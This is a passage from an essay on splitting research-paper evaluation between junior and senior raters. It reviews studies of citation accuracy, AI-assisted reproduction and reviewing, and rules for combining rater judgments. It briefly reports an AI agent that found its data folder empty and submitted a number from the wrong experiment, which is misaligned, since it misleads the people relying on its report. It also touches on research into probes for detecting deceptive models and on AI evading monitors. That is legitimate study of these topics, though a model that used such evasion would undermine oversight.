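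Raters need little field knowledge here, but they do need to know that authors rename preprints and that many theses and workshop papers are missing from the main databases. İlter recommends keeping "not found" separate from "not checked", so that a failed search doesn't become an accusation. He made his judgments with an AI assistant and without a second human rater, so his count of 13 could be slightly off.

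Reviewers rarely do this work. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 77% of the 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

### Does the source say that?

Misrepresented sources are much more common than invented ones, at least in medicine, where researchers have studied them since the 1980s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. A "quotation" here is any statement that a paper attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. In one minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious case, a paper made a claim about memory in a brain disorder and cited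 sources that didn't mention the disorder.

The error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate between 5% and 46%. They found no improvement over time. Their earlier review, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, gave a higher rate, 25.4%, mostly because some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of quotations, and papers cite the same reference 1.56 times on average. With the new method, the older studies give 17.0%.

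If these rates applied to the probe paper, its forty references would be cited for about 62 statements. Ten or eleven of those statements would be wrong, five of them seriously.

Checkers agree fairly well on what counts as an error. Seven of the studies reported Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. If two raters each judged 16.9% of quotations wrong, a kappa of 0.73 would mean they agreed on about 92% of all quotations. When one marked an error, the other would confirm it about 78% of the time, far more often than the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study confirmed each other's "not correct" verdicts. The studies that reported agreement may have been the more careful ones, so 0.73 could be too high.

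Baethge and Jergas find that checking a quotation is often straightforward, though they acknowledge that there is no gold standard and that personal judgment always plays a part. Raters may agree less on minor errors. A written rule can prevent some disagreements. For example, many studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper, and raters who haven't agreed whether to count it will produce different totals.

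This check takes more knowledge than the existence check because the rater has to understand the passage. Suppose the probe paper cites an earlier work as showing that probes can detect deception, but the earlier work tested whether probes can detect false statements. A newcomer might treat these as the same, while someone who has read a few papers on the subject would know that a model's false statement can be a mistake rather than a deception. A junior rater can reduce this risk by copying the relevant passage beside the claim, so that a second reader can compare them without searching the source. The rater should mark the quotation as uncertain if its terms differ from those in the claim.

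### Is the source enough to support the claim?

A paper can describe a source accurately and still rely on it too heavily. The probe paper might state that probes work across many kinds of language model and cite a study of two small models. The study exists and did find that probes worked on both. Whether two models are enough depends on how much models differ and on what later studies found, which a senior rater is much more likely to know.

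The medical studies don't separately measure agreement on the strength of evidence. Their definition of a serious error covers sources that don't support a claim at all, which are easier to recognise than sources that support it only weakly. The 0.73 therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how well junior raters would judge the strength of evidence.

A junior rater can still do much of the preparation. For each important citation, the rater can note what the source measured, its sample size, and whether the citing paper left out any limits the source placed on its conclusion. The last is close to an ordinary check because the rater can compare the two texts. The rater can also look for retractions and failed replications.

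A senior rater doesn't need to see these notes for all forty references. Many citations only credit a method or give background, and the paper's conclusion would stand without them. If three citations support the assumption that a model told to lie behaves like one that deceives on its own, the senior rater can read those three passages and leave the rest to the student. This procedure can't reveal important work that the paper never cites. Finding it takes the same kind of search for prior work as testing a claim of novelty, and none of the 46 medical studies reported results on missing citations.

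## How much does AI assistance add to a junior rater?

Students can now use an AI agent to help them rerun code or look up citations. To find out how much the combination helps, researchers have to compare it with the student alone. They also have to compare it with the AI alone, because the student's time is wasted if the AI does equally well by itself.

### An experiment with ChatGPT in 2024

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, came close to making both comparisons. At seven one-day events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three. Human-only teams used no AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves. The models were GPT-4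 and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date.

Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, find coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. Robustness checks are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on the authors' choices. The organisers already knew about some of the coding errors. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables.

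| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage on any task, and they found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. That gap is statistically significant, but it may not hold generally, because human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. The share of known errors missed was also only about 4 percentage points higher for the assisted teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

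The average team missed 85% of the known errors, and the human-only teams missed roughly 78%. These teams included professors and had a single day for all three tasks, so a student with more time might do better or worse. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a junior rater who has read the code has found its bugs.

In focus groups afterwards, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the timings show no gain. Asking raters whether an AI tool helps them is a poor way to find out. The main results also don't separate students from professors, so they can't show whether ChatGPT helped or hurt juniors more than seniors.

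### Reproduction with a 2026 agent

Current agents can open files, install software and run code without a person passing material back and forth. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what this adds in a smaller experiment. Five of its co-authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4. Each attempt was limited to three hours.

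Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. The true ratio is probably higher, because five attempts by hand reached the time limit and no assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, a person only started the agent, which then did all the work. In the other six, human involvement ranged from a small suggestion to a complete redirection of the agent.

However, Nadgir and colleagues measured speed and not accuracy, since they had no verified answers for comparison. They also didn't ask anyone to look for errors in the original code, the task on which the ChatGPT users had fallen behind. They acknowledge that people learn about the code and data by reproducing a result by hand. A student who leaves the probe paper's code to an agent may save an hour but never open the data files, and so never notice that some test answers also appear in the training data.

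The same paper does measure the accuracy of agents working alone, on 39 reproduction tasks with known answers. The best agent solved all of them, and four others each solved 97%. When agents failed, their logs often contained a warning. Agents that repaired the original code got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that wrote their own. In one run, the agent found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. A student could catch this by reading the log, without rerunning anything.

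The agents' own confidence doesn't help raters decide which logs to read. In one test, five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Claims in AI-written reports

Checking claims against the literature is harder to automate than rerunning code, and harder for people too. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, recruited PhD students who had published in their fields as first authors. AI systems wrote long research reports answering the students' own questions, and the students judged whether the literature supported individual sentences from these reports.

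The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Of these, 120 contained a planted error, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and the other 23 were true. The students had to do well on the hidden claims to receive full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of them correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. A rater who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the test mostly measures whether people notice errors and provides little evidence about whether they wrongly reject true claims.

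Next, an AI agent judged the same claims and gave its evidence. When the agent and the student disagreed, the student decided whose argument was stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with better agents, the last of which used GPT-5. The three rounds together took the students about half as long as their original judgments. Huang and colleagues did not have a group of students reconsider their answers without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

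The published percentages for the first round convert to these counts:

| Student's first answer | Agent's answer | Student's final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The students and the agent together were right on 115 claims, more than the students alone (87) or the agent alone (104). In the ChatGPT experiment, the combination did not beat both. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent gave the students a specific claim to dispute and evidence to examine, while the assisted teams had to decide what to ask ChatGPT.

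The procedure misses errors that the student and the agent share, because only disagreements prompt a review. In 16 cases both were wrong, and none of these answers improved. These cases make up more than half of the 28 mistakes that remained after the first round.

Huang and colleagues chose PhD students partly because faculty members in their pilot often paid less attention to fine detail, despite their broad knowledge. Raters also did worse even slightly outside their specialty. For example, someone who worked on training language models was slower and made more errors when checking a report on how such models retrieve documents. A student who works on a paper's exact topic may therefore be a better choice for this check than a professor who works on a neighbouring topic.

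### Grading with a rubric

People with less training may add nothing when they only have to apply a written rubric. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having language models grade open-ended answers, measuring how far each grader's scores were from experts' scores. The simplest method, giving the model a single rubric, worked best. Breaking the criteria into smaller parts consistently did worse, which suggests that the fine splitting used for PaperBench's AI judge doesn't help on every task.

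The single-rubric grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and sometimes better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND describes the pilot as preliminary, and it covered student essays and answers about biology, not research papers. Non-experts also have less relevant training than the junior raters in the proposed split. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that students should spend hours matching text to rubric items when they have no code to run or sources to open.

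### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI assistance for reviewers took place at AAAI-26, the conference that had tripled its reviewing committee. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

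The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. But respondents also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of novelty and significance. The survey was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did.

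Among the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey can't show whether the rest were right to keep their view.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. It found 76% of the errors in correctness, such as faulty equations, and 75% of those in the experiments, but only 45% of those about significance. A single prompt without the five stages found 61%, 52% and 26%, respectively. The stage that looked only at significance found 53% of those errors, so some were left out of the final review. A junior rater could find these by reading the notes from each stage. Human reviewers did not take this test, so we don't know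 how many of the errors they would have found.

### Automation bias

A rater who works with an AI system may accept its suggestions in place of their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. This can lead the rater to approve a wrong answer, or to overlook a fault because the system didn't flag it.

The second kind could explain why the teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors, since raters may be tempted to move on when ChatGPT reports no problem in a block of code. But the assisted teams that used ChatGPT more found, if anything, more errors than those that used it less, which we would not expect if they relied on it too heavily. None of these differences was statistically significant. The assisted teams may have spent time writing prompts that they could have spent reading code.

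Huang and colleagues' data give a more direct measure. When a student was right and the agent was wrong, the student switched to the wrong answer in 4 of 23 cases, or 17%. This rate may be lower than in everyday work, because the students had already committed to an answer, knew that the agent made mistakes and had money at stake. The opposite problem was about as common. When the student was wrong and the agent was right, the student kept the wrong answer in 8 of 40 cases, or 20%.

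None of these experiments compared novices with experts, so they don't show whether novices are more prone to automation bias. Novices seem likely to be more prone to it on checks that require background knowledge, such as whether a study of false statements supports a claim about deception. If the check is only whether two numbers match, a novice can see the agent's mistake as easily as an expert can.

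Experience with the AI tool and experience in the field may both matter. In the ChatGPT experiment, assisted teams that had used AI more before the event found errors somewhat faster, but the evidence is weak. If the result holds up, a junior rater's training could sensibly include some practice with cases where the AI is wrong.

Hiring a second assisted rater is only a partial safeguard. AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more than human reviewers do, so two students who consult similar models may miss the same fault and take their agreement as confirmation.

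### Where does the human still add anything?

A rater improves on the AI by correcting its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the rater corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the rater changes to wrong ones. Then

gain from adding the rater = (1 − a)c − as

In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the agent was right on 104 of 143 claims, so a was 0.73. The final answer was right for 19 of the agent's 39 mistakes (c = 0.49) and wrong for 8 of its 104 right answers (s = 0.08). The gain was

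0.27 × 0.49 − 0.73 × 0.08 = 0.08

or about 8 percentage points. If c and s stayed the same, the gain would disappear once the agent was right 86% of the time, and beyond that the student would make the results worse. In practice both would change. A better agent's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, but students might also learn to overrule it less often.

How much AI assistance adds to a junior rater will differ between checks. When a paper comes with complete data and code, agents reproduce results so reliably that a student would probably contribute mainly by reading the log for shortcuts. When checking whether the literature supports a claim, students added something to a 2025 agent's work, but nobody has shown how much they add to a current agent's. People may add most when looking for errors in working code, since teams without AI did best at it, but the teams with AI used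 models that are now two years old.

A laboratory could measure this separately for each check. It would give the same papers, some with planted faults, to an agent alone, to students alone and to students with the agent. It should also have a second agent review the first one's answers. Huang and colleagues tried this with three agents, and the reviewed answers were always more accurate than the first agent's. Students with the agent therefore need to be more accurate than the two agents together, not just the first agent alone.

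This test would be slow with ordinary papers, because if the agent is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only 50 mistakes for students to correct. The laboratory should therefore add cases that the agent is known to get wrong, and use the agent's normal error rate when it calculates the gain. Including some senior raters would show whether juniors accept more wrong suggestions than seniors do. Half of the raters could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, to test whether this leads them to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

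For the probe paper, the laboratory could prepare one version with leaked test answers, one whose code tests only the first 100 answers, and one with neither fault. If the agent alone finds the leak as often as a student using the agent, and raises no more false alarms, the student can stop checking for leaks and spend that time checking the code.

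## Do separate judgments add up to a correct verdict?

The verdict can be wrong even if junior raters answer every check on the probe paper correctly. The rule for combining their answers may be poor, or none of the checks may cover the paper's main problem. Raters who see only part of the material may also lack the context to answer their own question well.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

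In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each person saw only one step. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An "expert", meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and choosing quotations from the review to support each one. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

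Some judges saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of them saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

Ought prepared each argument at three depths and collected 2,722 judgments on the 49 arguments in its main analysis.

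| Depth | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows add up to 51 because Ought collected 51 arguments but had enough judgments on every step for only 49.

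Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the judges learned something from the arguments. Ten of the 11 claims they accepted at depth 2 were true, which matters because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. But they rejected more than half of the true claims. The results don't show whether depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

These figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the results. The first was which of the judges' estimates to use for each step, such as the median or the lowest, and the second was the threshold that estimate had to exceed. Ought picked the values that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. At depth 2, these were the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate, and a threshold of 23%, so one very sceptical judge could cause an argument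 to be rejected. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%.

The settings made such a difference because judges' estimates of the same step varied widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false, so averaging would have hidden the doubts of the few judges who noticed a problem.

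### Why the judges missed absent evidence

Ought examined nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim, for example, was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but neither showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

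The second expert knew this but couldn't tell the judges, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review had no sentence about what the reviewer was *not* excited about. In other cases the relevant context was too spread out to quote. For example, one false claim described a group of activists as high-school students. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and only scattered details elsewhere showed they were adults.

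The probe paper could pass in the same way. One rater might confirm that the probe scores 92%, another that it beats the text-only classifier, and a third that the difference is significant. All three answers would be correct, and together they would seem to show that the probe detects deception. But the raters couldn't know from what they saw that the paper never tested a model that deceived without being told to.

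Some true claims failed because their evidence was indirect. A review might praise a film through two paragraphs of description without ever saying the film is good, and short quotations don't convey that praise. Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations and making each step simpler, but did not test either change. The experiment was also an extreme case of splitting, since its judges saw only a few quotations, while a student who checks the probe paper's statistics can read the rest of the paper.

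### Do finer criteria make AI judges more accurate?

Researchers have run larger experiments of this kind with AI judges, and the results conflict.

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, found a large benefit from splitting the judgment. Their method, DeCE, compares an AI system's answer to a legal question with a reference answer written by a legal editor. It calculates precision, the share of the AI's statements that the reference answer supports, and recall, the share of the required points that the AI's answer covers. Combined, the two correlated at 0.78 with lawyers' scores. When an AI judge gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4, the correlation was 0.35.

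The comparison favoured DeCE because the lawyers' scores also combined precision and recall, but that probably doesn't fully explain DeCE's result. Two other methods scored precision and recall without criteria written for each question, and their correlations were only 0.42 and 0.48. Specific criteria therefore seem to have helped, at least when an expert had already written down what a good answer contains.

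*Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a test closer to the evaluation of research. The researchers took reports by deep research agents, along with records of how the agents had worked, and planted one fault in a copy of each. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the damaged copy. The table shows success rates for judges that used a rubric to score either all of the material or only one step or passage.

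| Judge | Work record: whole | Work record: one step | Report: whole | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

A tie between the two versions counted as a failure, which probably explains how a judge could do worse than a coin toss. Judging smaller pieces helped in every comparison, by up to 34 points without a rubric. But the smaller piece put the planted fault directly in view, so the experiment shows only that judges notice more when they read less at a time. It doesn't show that their scores for all the pieces would add up to a good verdict on the whole. Judges who read everything were also better at recognising some faults, such as a report that had drifted from the question.

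For overall grades, Dev and colleagues found the opposite, since their AI judges did best with a single rubric.

Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers split. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. They had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Some judges listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference. Others listed the reference's claims and checked whether the candidate covered them, and others judged the answer as a whole. In one dataset, half of the candidates were correct as far as they went but left out half of the reference answer. Accuracy on that dataset was as follows:

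| Judge | Splitting the candidate | Judging the whole | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% |

Splitting the candidate answer was worst because a list of what an answer contains can't show what it leaves out. GPT-4.1 detected only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it split the reference answer. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the candidate answer worked about as well as judging it whole, or slightly better.

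The labels in this test were strict, since any large omission made an answer "partly supported". Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand using a less strict standard, and on those, judges who split the candidate did better than judges who assessed it whole. But the main result fits Ought's experiment, in which the judges could examine only the evidence somebody had given them.

This is another reason to write the probe paper's rubric before anyone opens the paper, starting from what any paper on detecting deception should contain, such as a test on more than one model.

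### Weighted sums, gates and weakest links

The simplest rule for combining the answers is a weighted sum, like the one that gave the probe paper 62.5%. It suits qualities that can make up for one another, such as clear figures and thorough documentation, but works badly for faults that make everything else irrelevant. Suppose Paper A fails only the check for overlapping test and training data, which carries 20% of the weight, so it scores 80%. Paper B has clean data, but some test answers are missing from its files, its significance test ignores the pairing, and it misdescribes a source, so it scores 75%. Paper A ranks higher, although its main result may be worthless and Paper B could probably be fixed in a week.

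Choosing better weights helps only if people agree on them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which two travel plans each meet some criteria that the other doesn't. One set of weights consistent with the rubric gives the first plan 0.70 and the second 0.30, and another consistent set reverses the scores. AI judges also seem to weigh qualities differently from people. In *What makes the whole?*, their overall scores for essays, summaries and dialogues could largely be predicted from their scores for separate qualities, but the implied order of importance had almost nothing in common with the order implied by human scores. An AI judge could therefore agree with a senior rater about every part of a paper and still rank it differently.

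A pass-or-fail gate is a condition that a paper must meet whatever its other merits. If "no test answer appears in the training data" is a gate, Paper A fails and Paper B doesn't. A laboratory can use gates for the few faults that invalidate a result and a weighted sum for everything else:

score = 0 if the paper fails any gate, otherwise the weighted average of the remaining checks

When work must pass every check, a single bad check can reject almost everything. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had AI judges grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems, where the researchers knew which reports were correct. Each report had to pass every check on a list. 96% of the correct reports passed a list of six checks written by a person, but 4% passed a list of twelve written by a model. Both lists rejected every flawed report, but the model's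 list also included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

Asgari and colleagues also worked out how to find the checks responsible. When a report fails, they divide the result equally among the checks it failed. A check gets credit for its share of the flawed reports rejected and blame for its share of the correct ones, so if two checks reject a correct report, each gets half the blame. The method also identifies checks that alone caught a particular flawed report, since deleting these does the most harm. It requires some reports whose true quality is known, but asking a model to review its checks without such reports made them worse. In one run, four rounds of review reduced the share of correct reports that passed the human-written checks from 97% to 6%.

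A weakest-link rule gives the whole the same score as its lowest-scoring part, as Ought did with its arguments. With yes-or-no answers, this is the same as requiring every part to pass, but the rule also works with degrees of confidence. Suppose a rater is 95% confident that the code gives the reported numbers, 90% confident that the test data are clean, and 40% confident that a model told to lie resembles one that deceives on its own. The paper's conclusion needs all three to be true. The average of 75% is misleading because the conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely of the three, which is 40%.

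If the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.34

Without assuming independence, it is at most 0.40, the weakest link, and at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60) = 0.25

The weakest-link rule is therefore slightly optimistic here, but it shows immediately which doubt matters. Raising confidence in the code from 95% to 100% would hardly change the result. The rule is too harsh when the weakest part is one the conclusion doesn't need, such as a citation that only gives background.

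### How small errors add up

Raters make mistakes, and gates multiply them. Imagine a sound paper that has to pass 30 checks. Each rater gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The probability that the paper passes all 30 is

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

so four out of five sound papers would fail. Nobody who looked at a single check would notice anything wrong with it. The assumption of independence isn't far-fetched, at least for AI judges. Asgari and colleagues could predict how many correct reports would pass a list by multiplying the pass rates of its checks, and the prediction was within 2 points of the actual rate.

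One remedy is to have three people answer each check and take the majority. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

The sound paper then passes all 30 checks with probability 0.993³⁰, or about 80%, but three raters need to give 90 answers instead of 30.

It takes less work to call in a second rater only when the first one fails the paper on a check, and to count the failure only if both agree. A sound paper then wrongly fails any given check with a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025, so it passes every check 93% of the time. The second rater gives only one or two answers per sound paper on average. But a real fault now escapes if either rater misses it, which raises the chance of missing it from 5% to almost 10%.

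Another option is to let a paper fail one check. In Asgari and colleagues' data, this raised the share of correct reports that passed a model-written list from 5.6% to 69.4%. But it also lets in flawed papers. The table compares the rules for a sound paper and for a paper with one real fault, again using 30 checks and 95% accuracy.

| Rule | Sound paper passes | Paper with one fault passes |
|---|---|---|
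| One rater, no failures allowed | 21% | 1% |
| One rater, one failure allowed | 55% | 24% |
| Second rater confirms each failure | 93% | 9% |
| Majority of three, no failures allowed | 80% | 0.6% |

A weighted sum avoids the multiplication, because a few mistakes among 30 answers hardly change the total. If all the checks have equal weight, a sound paper scores 95% on average and a paper with one real fault scores 92%. But the raters' mistakes typically move a score by about 4 points in either direction, so it can't reliably distinguish a sound paper from one with a single fatal fault.

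This is a good reason to have few gates and to assign extra raters to them. If only five of the 30 checks are gates, a sound paper passes all five 77% of the time with one rater each and 96% of the time with a majority of three. With three raters for each gate and one for each of the other 25 checks, the evaluation takes 40 answers instead of 90.

### When raters share errors

Majority voting works only to the extent that raters make different mistakes. All three raters may give the same wrong answer if an instruction is misleading or if they use the same AI system.

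The table shows how often a sound paper would pass all 30 checks if each rater's total error rate stayed at 5%, but part of it came from cases where every rater makes the same mistake. The remaining mistakes are independent.

| Errors that all raters share | Majority of three | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| 1 point of the 5 | 64% | 74% |
| 3 points of the 5 | 39% | 40% |
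| All 5 points | 21% | 21% |

If raters share three of the five points of error, going from one rater to three raises the pass rate from 21% to 39%, and adding more raters can't raise it above 40%. A majority of three also misses just over 3% of faults with these shared errors, compared with less than 1% when errors are independent.

AI judges seem to share errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms much more often than human reviewers did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different, cheaper kind of AI judge and describes the two in its title as "wrong in the same places". Replacing one of three similar models with a different kind of system may therefore add less independence than one would hope.

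Training raters to agree doesn't ensure that their verdict is correct. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which a panel of AI judges disagreed most. Afterwards the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people. A laboratory that trains its students until they give the same answers could likewise increase agreement without improving accuracy, unless it also tests them on cases where the right answer is known.

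Raters can share errors across papers as well as within one. If they all wrongly assume that a model told to lie is a good stand-in for a deceptive one, they will make the same mistake on every paper that relies on that assumption.

A majority can also outvote the one rater who is right. Ought got its best results by paying attention to the most sceptical judge, because most people believed the false claims. When a fault would invalidate the paper, it makes sense to ask a dissenting rater for evidence instead of counting votes. If one student out of three finds a test answer in the training data, the other two can check that line of the file.

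### Can anyone judge the whole from its parts?

Better rules for combining answers don't help if the problem lies in how the parts fit together. Critics of problem factorization, the AI safety term for splitting up intellectual work, think this happens all the time. They point out that people who design something together at work have to keep explaining their parts to one another, because a problem in one part often has its solution in another. A client who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract than one person who knows both. Businesses would profit greatly from a general way to divide such work, and the critics take the lack of one as evidence that finding it is very hard. They also note that a single part nobody can divide can make a method fail on a large problem.

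The probe paper could easily contain such a problem. Suppose the text-only classifier is given only the first 200 words of each answer, as described in the paper. One rater confirms that the code matches the description. Another examines the data and records that the deceptive answers are long, with the lie often near the end. Both are right, but only someone who knows both facts will realise that most of the lies fall outside the classifier's input, so its 84% is not a fair comparison.

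*Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 experiment that often comes up in this debate. People worked on programming problems for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone new. They solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. This participant made the most progress when the previous people had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

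That account supports the critics when nobody has found a good way to divide the problem. But it also suggests that people can work on a part without knowing the whole if the part has its own standard of success, as most checks on code and citations do. An organiser of the experiment thought it showed little about the larger question, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

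Defenders of splitting reply that large organisations achieve things no individual could, partly by dividing the work. They add that a system built from copies of one AI model could avoid some of the problems of human organisations, because its parts would not compete for promotion and its developers could refine one procedure and reuse it everywhere. The critics answer that shared goals aren't enough, since well-meaning people in small companies still have trouble coordinating. They accept that some work divides well, such as assembly-line work.

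The split between junior and senior raters requires much less than the defenders want to prove. Senior raters can keep the questions that can't be divided, so not every problem has to be divisible. Junior raters can also be given context. A student who reads the entire paper before starting on the checks might connect the 200-word limit with the long answers, and talking to the other raters for ten minutes would make that more likely.

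The form that raters fill in should also have room for such an observation. Ought's second experts knew what was wrong with many of the false claims but had no way to say it, because the rules allowed only quotations. A student whose rubric allows only "pass" and "fail" would be in the same position. An open question, such as "what would make the main result misleading even if every check passed?", would let the student report the problem. The question has no definite procedure, so it isn't a check, and the answer shouldn't count towards the score. But the senior rater could use the answer to find where two correct answers don't fit together.

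## Can importance, novelty and taste be broken down too?

The split leaves importance, novelty and research taste to senior raters, but each judgment may contain smaller questions that others could answer. A senior rater might call the probe paper unimportant because an earlier paper did the same thing, because probes probably won't work on larger models, or because preventing deception matters more than detecting it. A junior rater could look for the earlier paper, and an experiment could test probes on a larger model, but neither would settle whether prevention matters more. Senior raters can hand over more of their work if their disagreements are mostly about questions like the first two.

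### The TASTE study

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined such disagreements in AI safety research. The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supports four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to address those questions. After several rounds of filtering, 135 new proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One was to test whether an AI system can evade its monitors more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

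Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. They had more experience than the junior raters in the proposed split would have, but far less than many of the senior raters. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They were told to overlook flaws that are easy to fix, such as the choice of dataset, and to mark down ideas already carried out in a well-known paper. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their answers.

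Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that agreement between people who had persuaded each other wasn't counted. The table shows how often they preferred the same proposal out of two, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
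| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

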